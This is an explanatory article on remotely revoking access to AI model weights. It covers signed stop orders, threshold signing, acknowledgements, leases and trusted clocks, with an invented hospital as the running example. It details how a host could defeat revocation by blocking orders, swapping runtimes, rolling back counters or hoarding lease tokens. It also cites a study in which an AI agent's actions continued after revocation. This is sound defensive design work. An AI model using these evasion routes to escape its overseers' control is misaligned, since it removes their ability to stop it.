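# Remote revocation of access to an AI model's weights

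## What it means to revoke access to a model's weights

Remote revocation is an AI developer's ability to stop a model it trained from running on machines that someone else owns or administers. Developers no longer keep their models only in their own data centres. They also rent machines from cloud companies, and some now install proprietary models on customers' premises. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a page of customer cases, lists Deepgram, whose voice models run in regulated businesses' own facilities, and a joint offering from Dell and SpaceXAI. A developer may later want to stop such a model because it turns out to help attackers, the customer breaks the licence, or a government orders a halt.

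In public debate, the term "kill switch" covers all of this. A USA Today report of September 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, uses it for anything that might interrupt an AI agent, from a pulled plug to a restraint inside a chip. Revocation is narrower and depends mostly on who holds the model's weights and in what form.

### Weights, and how a machine loads them

Weights are the numbers that training produces. RAND's 2024 report on the security of weights uses the word for all of a model's learnable parameters. The other part of a model is its architecture, which specifies its layers and the order of its computations.

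The size of a model's weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a small model with 1.8 billion parameters, whose weights take up 3.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* puts a trillion-parameter model at hundreds of gigabytes on disk. A file that large is a lot to move over a network, but it fits on a portable drive.

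Before a model can answer questions, a serving program called the runtime must load its weights into the memory of an accelerator, the processor (usually a GPU) that does the arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, the runtime reads the weights from storage into the computer's main memory and then transfers them to the GPU. If the storage is in the cloud, the runtime often downloads them to a local disk first. Copies accumulate in the process. For example, the operating system keeps recently read files in main memory, so the model file was already there when Kabakibo and colleagues timed their loads. NVIDIA also notes that each additional instance of the model in a large cluster needs the weights, so operators are continually moving them between machines.

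Loading a model takes much longer than starting a reply. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports start-up times of about 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models of around 70 billion and 300 seconds for models above 400 billion, while a model that is already loaded begins its reply in under a second. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the weights in memory for as long as they can. Deleting the file from disk to revoke access does not stop a runtime that has already loaded it. Recovering from a mistaken stop takes minutes, provided that a usable copy and the permission to load it still exist.

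Encryption cannot remove the readable copy of the weights altogether. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that inference (the computation that turns a request into an answer) needs full access to the decrypted weights. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but the paper judges them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So wherever a model runs, its weights are readable in some memory, and the practical issue is who can access that memory.

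Once another party has a readable copy of the weights, nothing the developer does to its own copies affects that one. Running the model takes suitable hardware and a runtime, and capable runtimes are free. One example is vLLM, the open-source runtime that Kabakibo and colleagues studied. Copying the weights leaves the original unchanged and, unless somebody keeps a log, leaves no trace. A holder who promises to delete the weights therefore cannot prove that no other copy exists, even by showing the developer an empty disk.

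### Four acts that share a name

People use "kill switch" for at least four different acts, and each leaves something different behind.

Closing user accounts is the mildest form of revocation. The model keeps running for everyone else, and the weights stay where they were. In June 2026 the US government used an export control order to make Anthropic suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell American users from others, so it cut off everyone. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as dealing with access, not with the weights. Closing an account also does not always end the activity that prompted the closure. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the small program which turns a model into an agent can connect to another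 company's model.

A developer can also have the runtime reject all inference requests. But the weights remain on disk and often in memory, so anyone with administrator rights can restart the service or load the same file into a different runtime that doesn't reject requests.

A developer that has delivered the weights as an encrypted file can go further by withholding or wiping the decryption key, without which the file is useless. The file survives, so the developer can restore access by releasing the key again. But a runtime that has already decrypted the weights still has them in memory, so revocation is complete only when that memory is also cleared. Any unencrypted copy that someone made earlier also survives.

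Erasing every copy is the only one of these acts that destroys the weights, and the only one that nobody can reverse. It is also the hardest to confirm, because the copies include backups, cached files and versions that the host has trained further on its own data, since those versions retain most of what the original contained. Erasure may also be undesirable, because investigators will want to examine a model that has done harm.

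Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-September. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the technology down, and it lists these as separate capabilities. A developer under an emergency order would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, so "shut down" in the bill cannot mean "erase".

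Revoking access to a model on someone else's machines succeeds when the model can no longer produce output there. Closing accounts rarely achieves this. Making the runtime refuse requests works only as long as the host doesn't modify the runtime. If the host wants to keep the model, the developer needs control of the decryption key before any unencrypted copy of the weights gets out.

### Who controls the machine

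The host is whoever owns or administers the machines that run the model. How much a developer can do remotely depends on four resources: the power supply; the network, which carries any message; the clock, which software checks to see whether a permission has expired; and the storage, where copies accumulate.

| Arrangement | Power | Network | Clock | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
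| Cloud company hosts under contract | Cloud company | Cloud company, with settings the developer can change | Cloud company | Cloud company's disks, the developer's files |
| Customer hosts | Customer | Customer, who may disconnect it | Customer | Customer, backups included |
| Published weights | Each downloader | Each downloader | Each downloader | Each downloader |

A developer that hosts its own model hardly needs a revocation scheme. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. A large service is harder to shut off because it runs across many data centres, with backup systems designed to keep it running through an outage (The Indian Express, 2026). But the developer only has to coordinate within its own organisation and doesn't need any outsider's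 consent.

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in rented data centres, observes that developers who serve models from a cloud company's machines give up physical control of the hardware while the weights stay loaded there for long periods. The developer can still issue commands through the cloud's administration interfaces, known as the control plane, and this is ordinarily enough to stop a model within minutes. But the cloud company's operators typically have a control plane too, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such interfaces allow someone to shut a service down, duplicate it or change its security policy. A contract restrains the company from misusing them, and some clouds add technical limits. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro system to keep its own operators out entirely, and a third party has reviewed that design. The developer is relying on a large firm with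 a reputation to lose, which is reasonable in most cases but offers weak protection if the firm's government orders it to keep the model running.

When the customer hosts the model, the customer controls every item in the table. The customer can block a stop message by disconnecting the network. The customer can also extend a permission that expires at a set time by changing the machine's clock, unless the time comes from a source the customer cannot alter. Some customers, such as militaries, run machines with no outside connection. The developer cannot send a stop message to these machines and can only rely on having issued permission that expires by itself. According to Mondaq, shutting down a local installation remotely requires outside access to the device and an end user who has not tampered with it.

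A developer might accept such terms because customers with sensitive data want to run the model where they keep that data. According to NVIDIA's reference design for such installations, a hosted service protects the developer's weights, while open weights on the customer's machines protect the customer's data. NVIDIA recommends keeping encrypted weights on the customer's premises and decrypting them only inside protected hardware, which it sells. It says this should protect both the weights and the data.

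A developer cannot revoke access to weights once it has put them on the internet for anyone to download. The US telecommunications agency NTIA states that such developers "cannot rescind access to the weights" because, although a site like Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take the file down, people who already have it can share it by other means. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, likewise holds that nobody can recall a released model, and adds that users can remove its built-in safeguards. Even if a developer published a runtime that checks for permission before running the model, users would load the weights into one that does not.

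### A hospital with its own server room

St Aldhelm's, a hospital invented for this example, licenses a language model to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters. The hospital's rules forbid patient data from leaving the building, a constraint that NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes as common in healthcare and finance, so the model runs on two servers in the basement. It has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the weights take up 140 gigabytes, and a restart takes a little under three minutes based on the *InstantInfer* figures.

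The hospital's IT department controls the power, including the emergency generator. It also sets the servers' clocks, copies their disks every night to a backup store in another building, and can close the one connection that runs through the firewall to the developer. The emergency department has few doctors on duty at night and relies on the summaries, so an unexpected stop then would worsen patient care.

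A developer that has sent a model's weights to a hospital cannot close the doctors' accounts, because the hospital issues them. It can ship a runtime that refuses requests on command, but a determined administrator can replace that runtime. It can also ask the hospital to erase the weights and receive a letter confirming the erasure. If the weights arrived encrypted, the developer can also withhold the decryption key.

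### The cryptographic tools

A digital signature proves where a message came from. The sender computes it with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone alters a single character of the message, the check fails. The same method works for files. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to use signatures to confirm that a downloaded model matches the one its developer published. A signature doesn't guarantee that a message will arrive, or that its sender is still the only one who has the private key.

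Encryption turns data into a form that is unreadable without a key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights when they are stored on a disk (at rest) and when they are sent over a network (in transit). Neither measure covers the weights while the accelerator is computing with them.

A nonce is a random value used only once. Suppose the developer asks the servers at St Aldhelm's to report their state and includes a new nonce in the request. The servers must include that nonce in their signed answer, so a recording of yesterday's answer fails the check even though its signature is genuine.

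A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's own administrator. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the core of the operating system cannot read its memory, and the hardware disables debugging functions that could be used to watch or alter the program inside. It is the tool meant to protect weights while they are in use, but how well it withstands a host with physical access is disputed.

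Attestation is hardware-signed evidence of which software is running inside such an environment. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU at manufacture, and no software can access it. A checking service compares the signed measurements with known good values. The developer can store its decryption key with a service called a key broker, which, in the design NVIDIA describes, releases the key only after this check succeeds.

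### Three conditions of a working channel

A revocation channel works if its orders are authentic, take effect within a known time, and can reach every usable copy of the weights.

Both stop orders and permissions need to be authenticated. An intruder who can forge a stop order can switch off the summaries at St Aldhelm's during the night, when they are most needed. The Indian Express reports a general worry that building an off switch into software gives hackers another target. An intruder or the hospital itself could also forge a permission to keep the model running after the developer has revoked access. Signatures and nonces prevent most of these attacks, as long as the private keys stay secret.

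The relevant measure is the revocation delay, the time from the decision to revoke until the model can produce no more output. It includes sending the message, any wait for the next scheduled contact, and clearing the weights from memory. A slow channel can still be useful if everyone knows the maximum delay. A stop message to a server that may be offline has no maximum delay, and if no reply comes, the developer can't tell whether the server has stopped or is only disconnected.

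The condition about copies is the hardest to meet and to check. Speaking about AI systems in general, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro for *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." The developer doesn't have to account for encrypted copies as long as the host doesn't have the key, but any readable copy defeats the scheme. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), a paper on locking models with access keys, argues that hardware protections do nothing against misuse once the model has left the hardware. At St Aldhelm's, if the nightly backup saved a readable copy even once, the hospital would still have the model after the developer sent a genuine order and the runtime stopped within a second.

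## Stopping a model with a signed order

In the simplest revocation scheme, a model runs until its runtime receives a signed stop order from an authorised party. The developer puts a public key in the runtime before shipping it, and the runtime uses that key to check the order's signature. Engineers have long controlled other equipment with signed commands. *Trust Anchor Management Protocol (TAMP)* (Housley, 2010) specifies signed commands that change which public keys a remote device trusts, and it already includes most of what a stop order needs.

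### The case for running until told otherwise

If St Aldhelm's loses its outside connection, the emergency department still gets its summaries, because the runtime keeps the model running unless it receives a stop order. Failures at the developer's end don't interrupt the service either. A developer that loses its keys can no longer stop any model, but its customers' models keep working. By contrast, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that need regular fresh permission, and lists the destruction of the authoriser's keys as an attack that would permanently disable them.

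Orders can also be narrow. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes measures of increasing severity: limiting how fast a customer can send requests, suspending that customer, retiring one version of a model with notice, and closing the whole platform. It finds that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each document some of these measures. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes contract terms for AI agents, recommends narrowing what an agent may do wherever stopping it completely would cause significant loss. The parties would agree on the notice periods before anything goes wrong.

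Every use of the channel also leaves a record. Anyone with the public key can check an old order years later, and a gap in the numbering reveals a missing one. Under the contracts that *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes, the revocation document settles the legal status of anything the agent does afterwards, whichever technical control halted it. An order that a host ignored would still mark when further use became unauthorised, provided the signer had the legal authority to stop the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) sets out that authority law by law.

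### What the order contains

Suppose the developer learns that version 3 of the hospital's model sometimes omits drug allergies from discharge letters. Version 2, which is still on the servers, does not. The developer sends this order:

| Field | Entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Records model, version 3 | The order would also halt version 2 |
| Affected machines | Both servers at St Aldhelm's | Anyone could copy the order and use it at another hospital |
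| Action | Pause | The runtime could not tell a brief halt from a permanent one |
| Sequence number | 42 | Anyone could send an old order again |
| Issue time | 7 October, 02:10 | Investigators could not reconstruct the delay |
| Signature | Computed over all the fields above | Anyone could write an order |

In Housley's protocol, every device has a unique name, and a sender can also address a group of devices with one identifier. A developer could therefore send a single message to pause version 3 at one hospital or at all of them.

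The three actions differ in how quickly the hospital can recover. During a pause, the runtime refuses new requests but keeps the weights in memory, so service can resume at once. A stop also clears the weights from memory, and reloading them takes a few minutes. Wiping the key does everything a stop does and also destroys the servers' decryption key, so the hospital has to ask the developer for a new one.

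The signer raises the sequence number with each order. Unlike a date, the number works on a machine whose clock is wrong. Housley allows 64 bits for the number, enough for about nine quintillion messages, and also uses it to match each reply to its command.

A stop order's issue time is for people reading the log. The runtime should not reject an order because it looks old, since the hospital sets the servers' clocks and could move them forward until every order looked out of date.

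### What the runtime checks

The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, has a client verify the signatures on a new file, compare its version number with the last accepted one, check its expiry date, and save the result where a restart will not erase it. A runtime can handle a stop order in much the same way, leaving out the expiry date:

1. It reads the message up to a fixed size, so that an endless stream of data cannot fill its memory.
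2. It verifies the signatures and confirms that these signers may order this action.
3. It checks that the order names this machine and a model version installed on it.
4. It compares the sequence number with the highest one it has accepted, and rejects the order unless the new number is greater.
5. It saves the new number and the new status to permanent storage.
6. It carries out the action and sends a signed acknowledgement.

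The runtime has to verify the signature before it saves an order's number. Otherwise a stranger could send a fake order numbered in the trillions, and the runtime would reject the genuine, lower-numbered orders that followed. If the runtime also saves the status before acting, the model will still be paused when a server restarts after crashing partway through.

The signature defeats forgery. An intruder who changes "version 3" to "version 2", or invents an order outright, fails the second check.

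The sequence number prevents replay attacks, in which someone resends an old order. Suppose the developer fixes the fault and sends order 43, which lets version 3 resume. A week later, an intruder who recorded order 42 sends it again to switch off the summaries. The order's signature is genuine, but the runtime rejects the order because 42 is lower than 43. The same check stops the hospital from using an old resume order to undo a later stop.

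Housley's protocol accepts any number higher than the last, whereas The Update Framework requires each new file of top-level keys to carry exactly the next number. Housley's rule suits stop orders better. If the runtime had to receive order 44 before order 45, a host could disable the channel by blocking order 44. Under Housley's rule, the runtime can skip a missing order and report the gap, and the developer can reissue the instruction under a new number.

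Rollback is harder to prevent because it needs no message. An administrator who restores Tuesday's nightly backup on Thursday also restores Tuesday's sequence number and Tuesday's status, "running". The number protects against this only if the runtime stores it somewhere the administrator cannot reset. Petrie describes counters made of antifuses, circuit elements that can be written only once, and estimates that 2,000 antifuses would be enough to record a permission every day for five years. But he notes that writing to them requires an external high-voltage source, which an attacker might disable.

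An administrator can avoid all six checks by loading the weights into a different runtime. The signed order is therefore much less effective at protecting the developer from the hospital than at protecting the hospital from strangers.

### How many people must sign

If only one person holds the signing key, anyone who steals it can issue a false order, and a real order can't be issued if that person is too ill to sign. Threshold signing divides the authority among n people, any k of whom can issue an order together. The Update Framework uses it for all its main roles and counts each key only once, so nobody can reach the threshold by signing twice.

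An attacker needs k compromised signers to issue a false order. A true order is blocked if at least n − k + 1 of the n signers are absent, because fewer than k remain. The table compares two thresholds for a group of five. Its last two rows assume, for illustration, that each signer is out of reach 30% of the time at night and that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, independently of the others.

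| | 3-of-5 | 2-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised signers needed for a false order | 3 | 2 |
| Absent signers needed to block a true order | 3 | 4 |
| Chance that a true order is blocked at night | 16.3% | 3.1% |
| Chance that enough keys are stolen for a false order | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from three to two makes a blocked order about five times less likely and a false one about a hundred times more likely. The true risks are probably higher than these estimates because the events are not independent. One public holiday can take several signers away, and one phishing campaign can capture several keys.

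Whether the exchange is worth making depends on which mistake does more harm. A false pause interrupts the hospital's work until the signers reverse it, whereas a false resume gives doctors back a model that omits allergies. That is a reason to let two people stop the model but require more people to restart it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme with a similar asymmetry, in which the people affected by an AI agent contribute for or against it. The agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, which also prevents it from switching on and off whenever support shifts slightly.

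If two of five signers can stop the model and three can restart it, two who want it off and three who want it on can overrule each other indefinitely. Requiring four signatures to restart it prevents this, because any four of the five signers must include at least one who signed the stop.

If the threshold for stopping is low, a thief with two keys could shut off the summaries every night, and the hospital would have to wait each time for four people to sign. Petrie suggests separate keys for separate batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft, and a developer could do the same for separate customers. The developer could also let two people order a pause but require three or four to wipe a key, since the hospital cannot recover from a wipe until the developer sends a new key.

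Some of the signers can come from outside the developer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an option in which a group of states signs any change to the rules that AI chips enforce.

### Acknowledgements and silence

After carrying out order 42, the runtime should reply with the order's number, its own name and the result, signed with a key that belongs to that machine. Replies in Housley's protocol include codes for specific failures, such as a bad signature, a sequence number that is too low or a message meant for another device, so the developer can correct the mistake.

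What an acknowledgement proves depends on when the runtime sends it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how to withdraw an AI agent's permission to use tools such as files and databases. It divides revocation into six stages. In the first three, the issuer records the order, queues it for sending, and gets confirmation of delivery. The receiver then stores the order, and every gateway (a program that passes the agent's requests to the tools) enforces it. At the sixth stage, no forbidden action takes effect.

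In their main experiment, two receivers each passed orders to four gateways. The researchers blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways and left every other link working. That receiver still stored the order and reported success, but 112 of 225 test requests took effect after the revocation. The result was the same in each of 30 rounds and again on a second set of machines. The proportion means little, because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 requests to the blocked gateways. The important finding is that the issuer's records looked the same as in a successful revocation. When an AI agent could choose its own next steps, the gateways refused all 31 of its later requests when orders were delivered normally. With the link blocked, they let through 344, of which 145 changed files or databases.

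Liu and colleagues also prove that no monitoring system can close this gap if it observes only the first four stages, because successful and failed revocations can produce identical records up to that point. An acknowledgement sent on receipt of a stop order therefore shows only that the order arrived, so the runtime should wait to send it until it has cleared the weights from the accelerator's memory. Even then, the developer has to trust the runtime's report, because it can't check the files and the database directly inside a hospital, as Liu and colleagues did in their tests.

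The reply can also be false. Housley warns that anyone who steals a device's private key can sign replies as that device. The hospital has physical possession of the servers, so if it can extract that key, it can report "stopped" and keep the model running.

A missing reply is even harder to interpret. The servers may be off for maintenance, the order may have been lost, the reply may have been lost after the model stopped, or an administrator may have blocked the order and kept the model running. Some equipment cannot reply at all, such as Housley's example of a GPS receiver that can only show the result on a screen. The developer can safely resend the order. A runtime that has already processed order 42 will reject the second copy because of its number, and if it signs that rejection, the developer learns that the first copy arrived.

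### Replacing a stolen signing key

The developer also has to be able to replace the signing keys without visiting every customer. In The Update Framework, a new list of top-level keys must be signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. If the old list required two signatures and the new list requires three, the client checks for two signatures from old keys and three from new ones. A machine that has been offline for a year downloads each list it missed, in order, and checks each one the same way.

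The owner can replace stolen keys by signing a new list of keys, as long as the thief has fewer keys than the number needed to sign. A thief with enough keys can sign a new list too, and The Update Framework then requires the owner to deliver new keys by some other route. It recommends keeping the top-level keys offline to make such a theft very unlikely.

Housley's protocol adds an emergency key. Each device stores a second public key in encrypted form, and the owner keeps the matching private key in reserve for a single use. If someone steals the main key, the owner signs a replacement with the emergency key and includes the code that decrypts the stored copy. The device then replaces both keys. But the main key can authorise the same replacement, so a thief who acts before the owner could install new keys and lock the owner out.

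A thief with the signing key can also do lasting damage. The Update Framework's *Security* page describes the fast-forward attack, in which someone raises a version number so far that the client treats every later genuine file as out of date. A thief could similarly sign a stop order with the highest possible number, and the runtime would then reject every later genuine order. In Housley's protocol, each signing key has its own counter, so installing a new key also starts a new count. The developer can cause a milder version of the problem by losing track of its own numbering, but it can recover by checking its log or querying a device for the last number it accepted.

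A host such as a hospital wants to replace a stolen key that could stop its model, but it has less reason to accept the replacement if the thief is using the key to keep a revoked model running. The Update Framework points out that whoever controls the source of the updates can withhold a new key list without stealing a key.

### When the host drops the message

Everything so far assumes that the order arrives, but St Aldhelm's can block it with a single firewall rule. Signatures cannot help, because the runtime never receives an order to verify. The Update Framework has the same limit for software updates, because an attacker who can intercept a client's traffic can always deny it service.

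Phone manufacturers have faced this problem for years. An owner or administrator can remotely erase a lost Apple device, which, according to Apple, makes all its data unreadable. But the command has to reach the device. Apple's *iCloud User Guide* says that an offline device starts erasing itself the next time it is online, and that an owner who finds it before then can cancel the request. O'Reilly's *Erase Your Device* adds the qualification "if it ever connects again".

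The acknowledgement has the same weakness as in the gateway experiment. Microsoft's *Acknowledging a Remote Wipe Directive* covers devices that synchronise with a company's mail server. The device reports the result and should then destroy its data. If it fails between these two steps, the administrator has a confirmation but the data still exists.

Remote wiping is still useful, partly because the passcode already protects the data and partly because most people who steal or find a phone want to use it online, and the phone receives the command when it connects. The second reason doesn't apply to a language model in a hospital basement, because doctors reach it over the internal network and it writes discharge letters just as well without an outside connection. The hospital could block stop orders indefinitely and lose little except updates and support.

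Defenders of stop orders reply that the developer can send the message by several routes. Apple lists three ways to start a remote wipe: a company's device management service, iCloud and Microsoft's mail system. Petrie proposes using satellite links or physically delivering storage devices when a network fails, although he means this for permissions, not stop orders. Housley's commands can also be stored as files, so a technician could carry one into the basement on a USB stick.

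Extra routes protect well against accidents. If each of three routes fails 5% of the time and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together about once in 8,000 attempts. Extra routes also help against an intruder who controls only one of them. They help much less against the host, because every route ends at a machine the host owns. The hospital can make all three fail together by closing the firewall, disconnecting a satellite receiver and refusing to let the technician in.

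*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward while they remain inside data centres. If the host is unwilling, though, someone with the legal power to do so must enter the building and cut the electricity, so the revocation is no longer remote.

No improvement to the message can remove this limit. Liu and colleagues state that without guaranteed delivery times, no protocol can ensure that an unreachable machine receives notice that its permission has ended. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) measures a revocation scheme by the number of unauthorised operations that can still run after the authority has begun to revoke. If the host keeps blocking a stop order, that number has no upper bound. Petrie concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places,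 so he designed his chips to halt automatically unless they have recently received permission to run.

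## Permission that lapses unless it is renewed

Under a lease, the runtime at St Aldhelm's may serve the model only until a set time, and the developer extends that time by sending new permission at regular intervals. To revoke access, the developer stops sending these renewals. The hospital can still close its firewall, but this now blocks the renewals, and the model stops when the current lease runs out.

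A lease lapses unless the host receives a renewal from the developer, so the party that controls the network also needs it to work. A stop order, by contrast, works only if the developer can get a message to a machine that someone else controls. Under a lease system, the developer doesn't have to know where every machine is or guess what a missing reply means, because every runtime that enforces leases will have stopped once the longest one runs out.

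A lease doesn't stop an administrator who has readable weights from running them in a different runtime, which is a reason to tie renewal to the decryption key. A lease can also stop the model unintentionally. If a digger cuts a hospital's network cable, the runtime can't distinguish the lost connection from a revocation, and the emergency department loses the model's summaries.

### Leases in file storage

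Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the technique for a problem unrelated to safety. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server to avoid fetching them repeatedly. When someone changed a file, the server had to make sure no workstation kept using the old copy. Gray and Cheriton had the server attach a lease to each copy. They define a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a limited time.

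In their example, a workstation receives a program file with a 10-second lease. During that time, it can use its copy without contacting the server. After that, it has to check again. If someone installs a new version while the lease is active, the server must first get approval from every leaseholder. If one of them is unreachable, the server waits for that lease to expire, so a broken workstation delays everyone else by at most ten seconds.

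The paper compares this with the Andrew file system, whose later version in effect gave workstations leases that never expired and relied on the server to notify them of changes. If a notice couldn't get through, the server made the change anyway, and the workstation could keep using old data. Andrew's designers limited the damage by having workstations contact the server every ten minutes. A model that runs until it receives a stop order has the same weakness but no regular check to limit it.

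Short leases add network traffic because the holder has to keep renewing them. Gray and Cheriton estimated how much from a record of one workstation's file use while it recompiled a program. A 10-second lease cut the checking traffic to 10% of what it would be if the workstation checked every time it used a file. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired. The sample is tiny and the machines are obsolete, but a hospital that sends one short message every ten minutes has even less reason to worry about traffic. The length of a model's lease therefore depends almost entirely on what happens when something fails.

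Leases also help an authority that has lost its records. A file server that restarts after a crash only needs a record of the length of the longest lease it granted, and it waits that long before allowing any changes. A developer whose database of active permissions is destroyed could similarly refuse all renewals for the length of the longest lease and then know that no old permission was still valid. Gray and Cheriton describe the general idea as the ability to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication".

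Their guarantee covers crashes and lost messages but not certain Byzantine failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily or deceptively. They count a faulty clock among these. A hospital may well want to keep using a revoked model, whereas users in a 1989 computer laboratory had no wish to keep using an outdated file.

### Why web certificates expire sooner than they used to

Web security offers a large practical comparison between giving notice that permission has been withdrawn and letting permission expire. A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to that site. If someone steals the matching private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but visitors' browsers have to find out. Browsers traditionally asked the authority about the certificate or downloaded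 its list of revoked ones.

When the authority didn't reply, browsers commonly ignored the failed check and loaded the page, because refusing would have made every website depend on the authority's servers. This gave little protection against someone who had stolen a site's certificate. To impersonate the site, the thief usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, for instance by running the wifi in a café, and can then also block the browser's request to the authority. A stolen certificate therefore tended to remain useful until its expiry date, which the browser can read from the certificate without contacting anyone.

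Certificate authorities have since been shortening that period. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates free of charge, has offered 90-day certificates since 2015, and Let’s Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026) says that these are still the default. Subscribers can also choose certificates that last six days. From 15 March 2029, industry rules will cap the lifetime of all such certificates at 47 days. SSL Insights' *Let’s Encrypt mTLS Deprecation & 45-Day Certificates* (2026) gives the steps by which Let's Encrypt will get there:

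| Date | Default lifetime | How long a proof of control over the domain stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 90 days | 30 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 64 days | 10 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 45 days | 7 hours |

Let's Encrypt explains that shorter lifetimes limit the scope of a compromise and make revocation technologies more efficient. Before it issues a certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, but it may reuse an earlier check for the period shown in the last column of the table. If that check is 30 days old, the new certificate relies on evidence that may be out of date. A developer that renews a model's lease has the same problem if it relies on an old copy of its list of revoked customers.

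The change shows that very many independent organisations can renew their permissions automatically. But they renew over weeks, which leaves plenty of time to recover from a failure. According to the security company Encryption Consulting, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for two and a half hours in May 2026. A website with two days left on its certificate could try again later. If St Aldhelm's had depended on an authority with the same outage and a 60-minute lease, its model would have been off for at least an hour and a half.

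The parties also have different interests. A browser checks a certificate for a user who wants to know whether it is genuine, while the runtime at St Aldhelm's checks a lease on a machine whose owner may want an expired lease to pass. The history of certificates is therefore good evidence that expiry works better than notice when the network is hostile, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the person controlling the machine that does the checking is hostile.

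### A heartbeat, step by step

Suppose St Aldhelm's has a 60-minute lease and its runtime asks for a new one every ten minutes. At 02:00 it begins a heartbeat:

1. The runtime generates a nonce and notes the reading on its own clock. It sends the nonce to the revocation authority with the machine's name and the model version, signed with the machine's key.
2. The authority verifies the signature and looks up the current status of that machine and version.
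3. If the hospital may continue, the authority signs a token containing the nonce, the machine, the version and the length of the lease. If the developer has revoked access, the authority signs a refusal.
4. The runtime verifies the authority's signature and confirms that the nonce, machine and version match its request.
5. It sets the lease to end 60 minutes after the clock reading from step 1, and discards the nonce.

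The new lease ends at 03:00 even if the token takes several minutes to arrive. At 02:10 the runtime requests another renewal, which, if successful, extends the lease to 03:10.

If the 60 minutes started when the token arrived, the hospital could save up tokens and use them after a revocation. An administrator could let the runtime send a hundred requests with different nonces before the revocation and intercept the hundred replies. Each token would be genuine, and by delivering one just before each lease ended, the administrator could keep the model running for about four days after the developer had revoked it. Starting the timer when the runtime sends its request prevents this, because all hundred leases then end within an hour of the last request, and holding back a reply only uses up the time it grants.

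Gray and Cheriton made a similar adjustment. In their system, if the server grants a lease of length t<sub>s</sub>, the holder can use it for

t<sub>c</sub> = max(0, t<sub>s</sub> − (m<sub>prop</sub> + 2m<sub>proc</sub>) − ε)

where m<sub>prop</sub> is the time a message spends travelling, m<sub>proc</sub> is the time each end takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. If the delays add up to more than the lease, the holder gets nothing. This formula needs an estimate of the delay, which is reasonable on an office network but not when the host can choose the delay. Counting from the request avoids the estimate, because the runtime always sends its request before the authority signs the answer.

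A signed refusal lets the developer stop a cooperative host quickly. If the developer revokes access at 02:03, the runtime receives the refusal at 02:10 and can stop immediately instead of waiting until 03:00. A host that wants to keep the model will discard the refusal, so the runtime will receive no reply. When the developer promises a maximum delay, it should therefore assume that no refusal will arrive.

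### Clocks and counters

The runtime has to measure how much time has passed. It can't rely on the machine's ordinary clock, because the hospital's administrators set it and could turn it back every 50 minutes. Most computers also have a monotonic clock, which counts the time since the machine started and never runs backwards, even if someone changes the date. But if the runtime is in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others), the software that runs the simulation may be able to falsify the clock's readings. A trusted clock, which the administrators can neither set nor slow down, has to be part of the protected hardware.

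Gray and Cheriton point out that a holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after the server considers it expired, whereas a fast clock only makes the holder renew too early. They require the clocks to have a known maximum drift, but the clocks don't have to show the same time of day, since the server can state the lease as a duration.

A host can also freeze the whole machine. If the monotonic clock stops too, a lease with 50 minutes left will still have 50 minutes left when the administrator wakes the machine a month later. The hospital could save its last lease this way, but it would get at most 50 minutes of output, because the model can't run while the processor is frozen. Slowing the clock while the processor runs at full speed is much worse, because the model can then produce more output before the lease expires.

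A restart returns the monotonic clock to zero, so the runtime can no longer calculate how much of its old lease remains. Saving the remaining time to disk doesn't solve this, because an administrator could restore an earlier copy of the disk. The safest course is for the runtime to start without permission and request a new token before serving anything. The drawback is that a server that crashes while the connection is down can't resume until the connection returns, even if its lease would have lasted most of an hour.

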